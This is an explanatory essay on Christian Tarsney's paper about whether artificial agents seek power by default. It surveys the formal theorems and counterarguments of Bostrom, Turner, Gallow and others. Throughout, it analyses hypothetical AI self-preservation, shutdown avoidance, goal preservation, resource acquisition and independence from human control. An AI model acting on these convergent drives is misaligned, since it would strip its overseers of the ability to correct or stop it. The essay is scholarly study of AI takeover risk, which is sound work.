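# Christian Tarsney's "Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?" and the philosophical debate over instrumental convergence

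## The instrumental convergence thesis and the theorems offered for it

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (June 2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether artificial agents will tend to seek power whatever else they want. He roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the outside world, holds beliefs about that world and acts in the ways it believes will best achieve those goals. Nobody can say in advance which goals future agents will have, but if most possible goals made power worth pursuing, people could predict that an agent would seek power while knowing almost nothing else about it. This matters because an AI system might gain power at humanity's expense. Tarsney concludes that the claim that artificial agents will tend to seek power contains an element of truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

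The instrumental convergence thesis predates Tarsney's paper. It began with two informal arguments, from 2008 and 2012. Other researchers then tried to formalize it mathematically, and by 2024 philosophers were disputing both the arguments and the mathematics.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with its final goals. If someone saves money to travel, and wants to travel for no further reason, travel is a final goal and saving is an instrumental one. Most people value survival for its own sake, but an artificial agent might pursue it only as an instrumental goal, because it cannot work toward its final goals if it no longer exists.

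Predicting an agent's instrumental goals requires an assumption about how it chooses its means, usually that it maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 will therefore choose the middle outcome for certain over a coin toss between the best and the worst, which has an expected utility of only 0.5. Tarsney adopts this assumption because it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes and so leaves the content of the final goals open, but he does not consider it trivial. Some writers argue that every sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility, since other agents would accept series of choices that lead to sure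 losses. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument.

The standard reason for treating the final goals as unknown is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An excellent planner could want only to count the grains of sand on a particular beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

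Bostrom can answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved by them to act well, even without David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. An agent might grasp every moral truth but have some other desire strong enough to override any motivation those truths provide. Or it might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires.

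Orthogonality, however, is only a claim about which goals are possible. It leaves open how probable they are, so it does not justify treating an agent's goals as a random draw. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want anything else, though he sets this worry aside for the sake of argument.

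### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

Four years before Bostrom's paper, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Almost all of them would also protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed exceptions that would want to change theirs. He concluded that a system with harmless goals may still behave harmfully unless its designers take care. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He observed that people do not have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps them achieve many of their goals.

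Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis. In one long sentence he asserts that there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that this implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His list has five entries:

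- Self-preservation. If a goal lies some way in the future, an agent that is still around can work towards it. Software that copies itself easily may care little about any one copy.
- Goal preservation. An agent is likelier to achieve its present goals if its later self still has them. Even so, it might change a goal on purpose, for example to become a partner that others can trust.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own.
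- Better technology. An agent gets more of what it values out of the same inputs, at the price of developing the technology and learning to use it.
- Resources. Matter and energy can serve almost any project, if the agent has the technology to convert them.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler directly challenge the claim that goal preservation is a convergent instrumental goal. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

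Bostrom's argument becomes alarming when applied to resources. Even an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips, he suggests, could use more resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent will keep acquiring resources if doing so sacrifices nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do. His boldest predictions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could spread self-replicating probes through much of the observable universe. He is much more guarded about agents that face competitors of similar strength or lack easy ways to expand.

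Power plays little explicit part in either man's paper. Later writers made it the central item on the list. Tarsney quotes one of them, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, as holding that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". The change simplified the list, since life, resources, information and intelligence all add to an agent's ability to get what it wants. It also made the thesis depend heavily on how power is defined. Gallow remarks that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then of course every agent would benefit from it, and in the same sense every agent would benefit from cost-free birthday candles.

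The thesis still has forthright defenders. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, uses it to predict that a superintelligence indifferent to people would seek resources, freedom from rivals and independence from human control, whatever its ultimate goals.

### From what would help to what agents will do

Bostrom uses the word "implying" to infer one claim from another. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, as he had already done in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The premise, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. The conclusion, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Gallow makes the same distinction under different names. Both insist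 that any forecast about AI behaviour needs Goal Pursuit, while the familiar examples mostly support Goal Realization.

Gallow uses himself as an example of how the step can fail. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to secure it, and he would probably fail anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person assigns utility 0.9 to life as a billionaire, 0.7 to her present life, and 0.3 to a life spent trying and failing to make a fortune. If her chance of success is one in a thousand, trying has an expected utility of about 0.3. She should try only if her chance exceeds two in three, even though having the money would be good for her whatever that chance is.

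One reply is that a superintelligence would obtain resources and technology at much lower cost than people do. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to rule out. This seems right about costs, but it does not answer the whole reply. The chance of success also depends on ability, and an agent with the utilities just given would pursue resources and technology once its odds were good enough.

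Thorstad also argues that an agent with several final goals may reject a useful means because it conflicts with one of them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Bostrom notes many drawbacks and exceptions of this kind when he discusses each instrumental value separately, but his official statement of the thesis is stronger than that discussion supports.

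Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises an earlier difficulty, about what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal more probable, there must be a baseline for comparison. Sharadin argues that every fixed baseline gives wrong answers in some cases, and that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Acquiring vast resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent faces just those two options. The worrying claim would be that acquiring vast resources rather than moderate ones promotes almost any goal, and this is false for many goals. For example, a person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store does as well with one dollar as with a million. Bostrom's paperclip counter suggests a rejoinder, since more resources might always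 make success slightly more probable, though that small gain may or may not outweigh an agent's other reasons.

### The theorems of Turner and colleagues

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results meant to show that most goals make it optimal to gain power or keep options open. They attracted interest partly because informal argument had reached something of a stalemate. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which studies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

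Turner and colleagues model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the present state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, a state would be the whole configuration of the screen, and an action would be a move of the joystick. A reward function R assigns each state a number. The agent discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, a reward one step ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the discounted sum of rewards. They use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

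Power, on their account, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and let V_R(s, γ) be the greatest discounted sum that an agent with reward function R can expect when it starts from state s. They define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E( V_R(s, γ) − R(s) )

where E stands for the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. What remains is, roughly, the reward per step that an agent could secure from s, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has POWER 1/2. A state in which the agent can either stay for good or move to one other such state has POWER 2/3, the expected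 value of the better of two draws.

But these figures depend on D. If D puts all its probability on a reward function that rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that held for any choice of D, and they got it by comparing the structure of the agent's options.

Each policy the agent might follow from a state has a record of how often the agent would visit every other state, with later visits discounted. The set of these records represents the agent's options at that state. State s contains a copy of the options at state s′ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states, and leaving the others alone, turns every record available from s′ into a record available from s. The agent at s can then do everything it could do at s′, once the states are relabeled, and perhaps more.

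The word "most" also has a technical meaning here. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the comparison as favour its reverse. Turner and colleagues apply the same count to probability distributions over reward functions.

A small example, not from their paper, illustrates the counting. An agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, or go to a junction, from which it can move to state A or state B and stay there. Shutdown, A and B each get one of the rewards 3, 2 and 1. The agent is patient (γ is close to 1), so rewards along the way hardly matter and it goes to the final state with the highest reward.

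| Deal | Shutdown | A | B | Patient agent ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

The agent avoids shutdown in 4 of the 6 deals. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns deal 1 into deal 3 and deal 2 into deal 4. Each deal in which shutdown is best therefore has a partner in which survival is best, so survival is best in at least as many deals as shutdown. Survival is also best in deals 5 and 6, which gives it the majority. POWER, averaged over the six deals, is also higher at the junction, where the agent can take the better of A and B, than at shutdown (8/3 against 2). If ten lasting states were open to an agent that survives instead of two, and all rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only one deal in eleven.

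The agent's patience matters in this example. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead and compares the reward at shutdown with the reward at the junction. If rewards are assigned impartially, each is equally likely to be higher.

### What the theorems establish

Turner and colleagues prove that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. They also prove a similar result about actions. Suppose two actions lead into regions that the agent cannot enter in any other way, and the options after the first action contain a copy of the options after the second. Then, for most distributions, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second.

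Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so they also consider agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run possibilities, and they tend not to settle permanently in any one state. Models of a task often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, moving left means death and leaves the player in one "game over" state permanently, while other directions keep thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's actual score.

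Some of the theorems' limits are mathematical. The long-run theorem shows where agents tend to end up, but not how they get there. Turner and colleagues even construct an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, which very large gains on a few reward functions can raise, whereas "most" refers to the number of reward functions, regardless of the size of the gains. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments.

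The count is also a limited guide to real systems, because it gives every permutation of the rewards equal weight, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. This is the result that matters most for catastrophe, but they do not prove it. No theorem in the paper supports the claim about detriment to other agents. They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others, and the small case above includes no other agents.

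Turner's opinion of this work has changed. In a published exchange, a critic argued that studying optimal policies was misguided, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and tells us little about agents people could build. Turner defended the approach at the time, but he later added a note to the exchange conceding the point and calling his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. He has also rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies what a trained system wants. He now argues that rewards shape a system during training, and that the system may acquire quite different goals. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later proved related results for decision-makers that need not be optimal, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

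None of this affects the proofs. Turner still thinks we can learn something interesting from the original theorems about the utility functions an agent might use internally when it plans. Read that way, they come close to the question that interests Tarsney, who has two complaints about the whole family of power-seeking theorems. First, they assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time, which is a substantial assumption about its final goals. Second, they assume a good deal about its circumstances. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, for example, the agent allocates resources among separate regions of its world, under fixed rules for how resources produce more resources. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees and lets the agent assign any utilities to the final outcomes.

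## Tarsney's definitions of power and what he proves about them

Some ordinary goals cannot be expressed as the discounted rewards that Turner and colleagues assume. One example is a traveller's goal of seeing ten cities once each, if a state records only which city she is in. Tarsney's decision trees can represent this goal because a final outcome can record the whole trip. He assumes so little that most of his proofs are short, but he also proves that his assumptions are too weak to settle every choice an agent might face.

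### Decision trees and random agents

A decision tree maps the choices and chance events that an agent may face. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, while the branches at each chance node have fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome. Tarsney requires the tree to be finite, with a finite number of possible outcomes and at least three of them.

A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node it might reach. Once the agent has a strategy, only chance events remain uncertain, so each strategy produces a lottery, an assignment of probabilities to the possible final outcomes. With three outcomes, the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.3 and the third 0.2. The option set at a point in the tree contains all the lotteries the agent can bring about from there. Since a strategy may involve tossing a coin, an option set that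 contains two lotteries also contains every mixture of them.

The lotteries over three outcomes fill a triangle, and each corner is the lottery in which one outcome is certain. An option set is a point, a line segment or a filled polygon in the triangle.

An expected-utility maximiser judges a branch by the best lottery in that branch's option set. Its past choices and the other branches it could have taken don't affect this judgment. Tarsney can therefore represent an instrumental goal as a ranking of branches and ask whether agents with unknown final goals will tend to follow a given ranking.

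To represent ignorance about final goals he uses a random agent, whose utility function comes from a probability distribution over all the ways of giving each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The distribution must meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric. Any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as the same utilities dealt out to the outcomes in a different order.
- It is regular. With three outcomes, the possible utility functions form a cube, and every part of the cube that has any volume must have some probability of containing the agent's own.
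- It is almost surely non-uniform. There is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such a system would in effect have no final goals.

The random agent also breaks ties at random and is certain that its utilities will stay the same. Tarsney deliberately does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, or that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The three conditions allow distributions on which nearly every agent is delighted with nearly every outcome, as well as ones on which nearly every agent is disappointed with nearly every outcome.

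Suppose a random agent must choose between two branches, and some relation ranks one above the other. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. A probability of 50.01% is enough for strict convergence.

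### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and he makes "wide range" precise in four ways. The simplest is inclusion, by which one branch gives more power than another if its option set contains all the lotteries in the other's option set and at least one more. His Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

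An example with invented numbers shows why. A narrow branch offers only the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A wide branch offers that lottery or outcome 1 for certain. Write u1, u2 and u3 for the utilities of the three outcomes. The agent does better on the wide branch when

u1 > 0.5 × u1 + 0.3 × u2 + 0.2 × u3,

which simplifies to u1 > 0.6 × u2 + 0.4 × u3. If the utilities are independent and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, this happens half the time. In the other half the agent would take the original lottery on either branch, so it tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the wide branch 75% of the time.

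The general proof follows the same lines. An agent can never do worse with the larger option set, so Tarsney only has to show that it sometimes does better. Take a lottery that is in the larger set but not the smaller one. Because option sets contain all mixtures of their members, a straight line can separate this lottery from the smaller set (with more than three outcomes, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent is needed). The direction of that line corresponds to a utility function on which the extra lottery has higher expected utility than everything in the smaller set. This remains true if the utilities change slightly, so there is a region of such utility functions, and regularity gives that region a positive probability.

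Interiority is a more demanding definition. A lottery lies in the interior of an option set if the agent could shift its probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. One branch gives more power than another if the interior of its option set contains the other's entire option set. Tarsney proves that power in this sense is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2). On the stronger branch, an agent that is not indifferent among all the outcomes can improve on its favourite lottery from the weaker branch by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

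Tarsney also applies these results to the risks agents will take for power. He imagines an agent that can either settle for a weaker position or take a gamble that leads to a stronger position unless it ends in a bad outcome. If the stronger position is superior by interiority, every agent with non-uniform utilities will gamble when the risk is small enough. If it is superior only by inclusion, some still will, but others will refuse any risk.

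A simple calculation, which Tarsney does not make, shows roughly how much risk the agent would accept to gain power. Suppose the stronger branch always lets the agent move 5 percentage points of probability from its worst outcome to its best, compared with its favourite lottery on the weaker branch. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the stronger position has at least 0.05 more expected utility. The gamble is then worth taking at any risk below 5%, even if losing means the worst outcome.

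Because of its interiority condition, Proposition 2 does not apply to people who can already get some outcome for certain. In Sharadin's example of the stick of gum, one dollar already makes the gum certain. A certain outcome is a corner of the triangle, and no option set has a corner in its interior, so a million dollars can at most be superior by inclusion.

### Survival, information and resources

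Tarsney argues that, given some idealisation, several entries on the traditional lists of convergent goals are special cases of these two relations. Survival is the simplest case. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, so its option set contains a single lottery. If the agent could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival is superior by inclusion to destruction. Tarsney thinks it is typically superior by interiority too, unless the lottery that follows destruction lies exactly on the edge of the survivor's option set.

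The idealisation is that an agent that survives but does nothing leaves the world just as it would be if the agent had been destroyed. This fails if other people respond to the agent's continued existence, or if the outcomes themselves differ according to whether the agent exists. The step to interiority also requires that the surviving agent be able to shift probability between any two outcomes. An agent cannot do that if its actions affect only a few of the things that distinguish one outcome from another.

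Information can similarly expand an agent's options. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes. An agent that must choose without looking has a 1/2 chance of winning whichever box it picks. If it can look first, it can win for certain, lose for certain, or ignore what it saw and keep its 1/2 chance. In general, an agent that acquires free information can still act as it would have without it, so its option set never shrinks and may grow. Tarsney also includes in this category cognitive improvements that help an agent extract more from the evidence it already has.

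This argument is closely related to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which says that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that gathering evidence before acting is rational only when it is a way to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Tarsney's version requires that the information is free and that acquiring it leaves the average odds attached to each action unchanged, and neither condition holds when an agent gives itself away by spying.

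Tarsney acknowledges that the case for resources is weaker. Having more money, energy or computing power would be superior by interiority if it made an agent more effective at pursuing any end, but it is a considerable idealisation to suppose that any resource is useful for every end.

More generally, most choices, perhaps all, involve trade-offs in which each action closes off something that another leaves open, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank a real agent's options. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still be informative. Economists learn from the theory of infinitely repeated games, although nobody plays a game forever. This is a fair defence of studying the two relations, but it doesn't show how closely any actual choice resembles the ideal one. Tarsney therefore looks for a relation that ranks more pairs of branches.

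### Allowing for relabelled outcomes

If we do not know what an agent wants, a measure of its power should not depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about. An agent that can guarantee outcome 1 or outcome 2 seems exactly as powerful as one that can guarantee outcome 3 or outcome 4. Tarsney's third relation, permuted inclusion, therefore lets us relabel the outcomes on one branch before comparing it with another. A branch has at least as much power as another if its option set contains a relabelled copy of the other's option set, and more power if it also contains anything else.

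According to Proposition 3, this relation is weakly convergent but not strictly or absolutely so. The proof of weak convergence relies on symmetry. Tarsney argues that a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Adding further lotteries to the copy can only make it more attractive.

The argument is sound when the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, since the same swaps turn the copy back into the original. It can fail when the relabelling moves outcomes in a cycle, which Tarsney's definition also permits. The following counterexample is not in his paper. One branch offers only the lottery (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and another offers only (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the same lottery with each probability moved one place along. The branches have equal power by permuted inclusion, so a random agent should be equally likely to choose either. But suppose the agent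 gives two outcomes utility 1 and the third utility 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one with utility 0.

| Outcome with utility 0 | Expected utility of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Expected utility of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Outcome 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The agent chooses (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) two times out of three. This distribution is not regular, but a regular one that puts nearly all its probability close to these three utility functions gives almost the same result. Proposition 3 is therefore false as Tarsney states it, and the same problem affects Proposition 4, whose proof depends on it. Both propositions hold if a copy is defined using only swaps of pairs, as Turner and colleagues define it. Tarsney's own examples all use such swaps. Tarsney (2025) listed the paper as under review in his August CV.

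One of those examples shows why permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent. Going up gives the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) over outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down gives more power. But compared with the upper lottery, both lower ones only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Agents that prefer outcome 1 therefore go up and agents that prefer outcome 2 go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra option below doesn't change this, because it is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

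Tarsney's fourth relation, permuted interiority, requires the relabelled copy of the less powerful branch's option set to lie in the interior of the more powerful branch's option set. With relabelling again restricted to swaps, this relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Proposition 4). Suppose, using invented numbers, that one branch offers only the lottery (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while the other offers (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) and their mixtures. The second branch's options form a small triangle around (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which is the first branch's lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so the second branch gives more power.

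An agent that cares only about outcome 1 will nevertheless choose the single lottery, which gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.6, because the triangle offers at most 0.35. Regularity ensures that agents much like this one have a positive probability, so the convergence is not absolute. Tarsney reaches the same correct conclusion in his appendix, but the example he uses there does not quite work. In that example, the supposedly more powerful branch offers outcome 1 for certain or outcome 2 for certain, and the other offers an even chance of outcomes 3 and 4. The first branch's option set is a line segment, which has no interior by his own definition, because any shift of probability towards outcome 3 or outcome 4 leaves the set.

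The triangle also shows why the convergence is strict. By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer the single lottery or its swapped copy at the centre of the triangle. But some agents that slightly prefer the single lottery to the copy prefer another lottery in the triangle to both. For example, an agent with utilities 0.51, 0.50 and 1 values the single lottery at 0.556 and the copy at 0.553, but it values (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) at about 0.578, so it chooses the triangle. Such agents make the triangle the more likely choice. Tarsney proves that there are always some of them, though there need not be many. If the utilities are independent and all values are equally likely, a random agent chooses the triangle about 55% of the time.

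### Why there is no complete ranking

All four relations leave many pairs of branches unranked. Tarsney considers whether another measure could give every branch a power score such that random agents would tend to choose branches with higher scores. One candidate is the average, over all possible events (sets of outcomes), of the highest probability the agent could give each event.

Proposition 5 rules out every measure of this kind. No relation that ranks all pairs of branches can be weakly convergent while its strict part, "more power than", is strictly convergent. The proof needs only one pair of branches, which can be illustrated with three outcomes. On the removal branch, the agent eliminates one outcome of its choice, and the other two get probability 1/2 each. On the boosting branch, the agent gives one outcome of its choice probability 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

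If the agent has utilities 1, 1 and 0, removing the bad outcome guarantees a good one, for an expected utility of 1, while boosting gives only 4/5. If it has utilities 1, 0 and 0, boosting gives 3/5 and removal only 1/2. More generally, if the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, removal gives (1 + m)/2 and boosting gives 3/5 + m/5, so removal is better exactly when m is greater than 1/3.

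Tarsney's three conditions leave open where m is likely to fall. Under one permitted distribution, nearly all the probability lies close to the arrangements of 1, 1 and 0, and a random agent almost always chooses removal. Under another, it lies close to the arrangements of 1, 0 and 0, and the agent almost always chooses boosting. So whichever branch a complete ranking places higher, some permitted distribution makes agents likely to choose the other, and a ranking that treats the branches as equal also fails. The averaging measure, for example, gives removal a score of about 0.69 and boosting 0.65, but agents drawn from the second distribution would still almost always choose boosting.

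Tarsney explains the result by distinguishing agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly ideal and mainly wants to protect itself from the few bad ones, while a hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and mainly wants to raise the probability of the few it values. Both want power, but of different kinds, and neither kind is simply greater than the other. An agent whose utilities cluster around a middle value, with a few extremes, wants control over the extremes. An agent whose utilities divide evenly into good and bad wants to secure some good outcome and cares little which.

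A definition of power that rests on conceptual analysis alone must therefore either leave some choices unranked or fail to predict what random agents will do. The proof needs only one pair of branches, so Proposition 5 does not show how often real choices are of this kind. More information about the agent's goals could settle many such choices. If the utilities were independent and all values equally likely, for instance, m would exceed 1/3 with probability 2/3, and removal would be the better prediction. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research because the hard part is justifying a particular distribution for the agents people will actually build.

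## Gallow's model of random desires and why its verdict is more sceptical

Gallow assumes a more specific distribution than Tarsney does, which lets him calculate some probabilities that Tarsney leaves open. In *Instrumental Divergence* he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose final goals, or "intrinsic desires", are completely unknown. He asks which choices instrumental rationality alone would make likely. By his deliberately weak definition, an act is convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts. Even by this standard, he finds no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources. He does find biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later.

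### Sia's desires and grand-world decisions

Gallow uses "world" for a complete way that things could go. Sia's desires give each world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies them. These numbers work like Tarsney's utilities, except that they have no upper or lower limit. Gallow makes three main assumptions about how likely the various numbers are:

- Every world has the same average utility, which he calls μ.
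- A world's utility is as likely to lie a given distance above μ as the same distance below it.
- The utilities are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives no clue to how much it likes the others.

He also has to decide how much detail the description of a world includes. Suppose Sia can bring about any world it likes for certain, or can perform an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. If the same world can result from different acts, the uncertain act is never better than all the certain ones, because Sia could pick its favourite world. But Sia might enjoy not knowing what the future holds. To allow for this, the description of a world must include which act Sia chose, so no world can result from two different acts. Gallow calls a choice described this way a grand-world decision. He proves that for any act available in such a decision, infinitely many possible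 desires make that act better than all the others.

He thinks real choices are grand-world decisions. If Sia mainly wants to calculate the digits of π, for example, it may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to gather resources, and a model should not exclude that preference in advance.

### Choosing between single acts

When Sia compares any two acts, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow proves this as his Proposition 3, and it holds however the acts differ and whether or not a world's description includes the choice. We can show this more quickly than his appendix does by reflecting each utility in any assignment about the average, μ, so that a world 2 points above μ falls 2 points below it. Under Gallow's assumptions, the reflected assignment is as likely as the original, and the reflection reverses Sia's preference between the two acts.

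With three or more acts the odds can differ. Here Gallow adds the assumption that all the utilities follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by what he calls its magnitude, the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that the act gives to the various worlds:

magnitude = √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The magnitude is 1 if the act leads to one world for certain, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more worlds. An average of many independent utilities tends to lie close to μ, so an act that leaves a lot to chance seldom has a very high or very low expected utility. An act that leaves little to chance is more often the best available option, and also more often the worst. Gallow argues in Proposition 4 that, other things equal, Sia is more likely to choose an act in a grand-world decision the greater the act's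 magnitude.

In Gallow's example, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He does not specify the acts, but the following ones would produce those figures.

| The act leads to | Magnitude | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| One world for certain | 1 | 38% |
| Two worlds, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four worlds, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% |

The bias is modest and bounded. By Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being Sia's choice, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The bound comes from the case of an act that spreads its probability over a huge number of worlds. Its expected utility is almost exactly μ, so Sia chooses it whenever the expected utilities of all the other acts fall below μ, and each does so half the time.

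None of this favours the items on Bostrom's list. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Cognitive enhancement might leave more to chance, since Sia cannot foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose. Self-preservation might too, since the world may be more predictable without Sia if it is a novel and disruptive agent.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

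To test goal preservation, Gallow gives Sia a choice between keeping its desires and changing them, followed by a choice between two prizes, a and b. If Sia changes its desires, it will certainly choose a. Suppose first that it cares only about which prize it gets. Half the time it now prefers b, so it keeps its desires. The other half it prefers a, which it will get either way. If it tosses a coin in those cases, it keeps its desires 75% of the time overall.

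The grand-world version must allow Sia to care about the change itself. There are four worlds, one for each combination of keeping or changing its desires and getting a or b, but Sia never reaches the world in which it changes its desires and gets b. Sia therefore chooses to change only if it prefers "change and get a" to both "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the utilities are independent and identically distributed, the exact figure is 2/3, since each of the three reachable worlds is equally likely to be the best.

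He does not think this holds in every decision. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible, and pressing it replaces this desire with a desire only to press the right-hand one. If the right-hand button reverses the change, Sia will press left, then right, then left again, because losing its desire is part of the best way to satisfy it. A bias towards keeping desires is also not the same as a bias towards staying alive. When a reader of an early draft suggested that it was, Gallow replied that an agent that dies neither keeps nor changes its desires.

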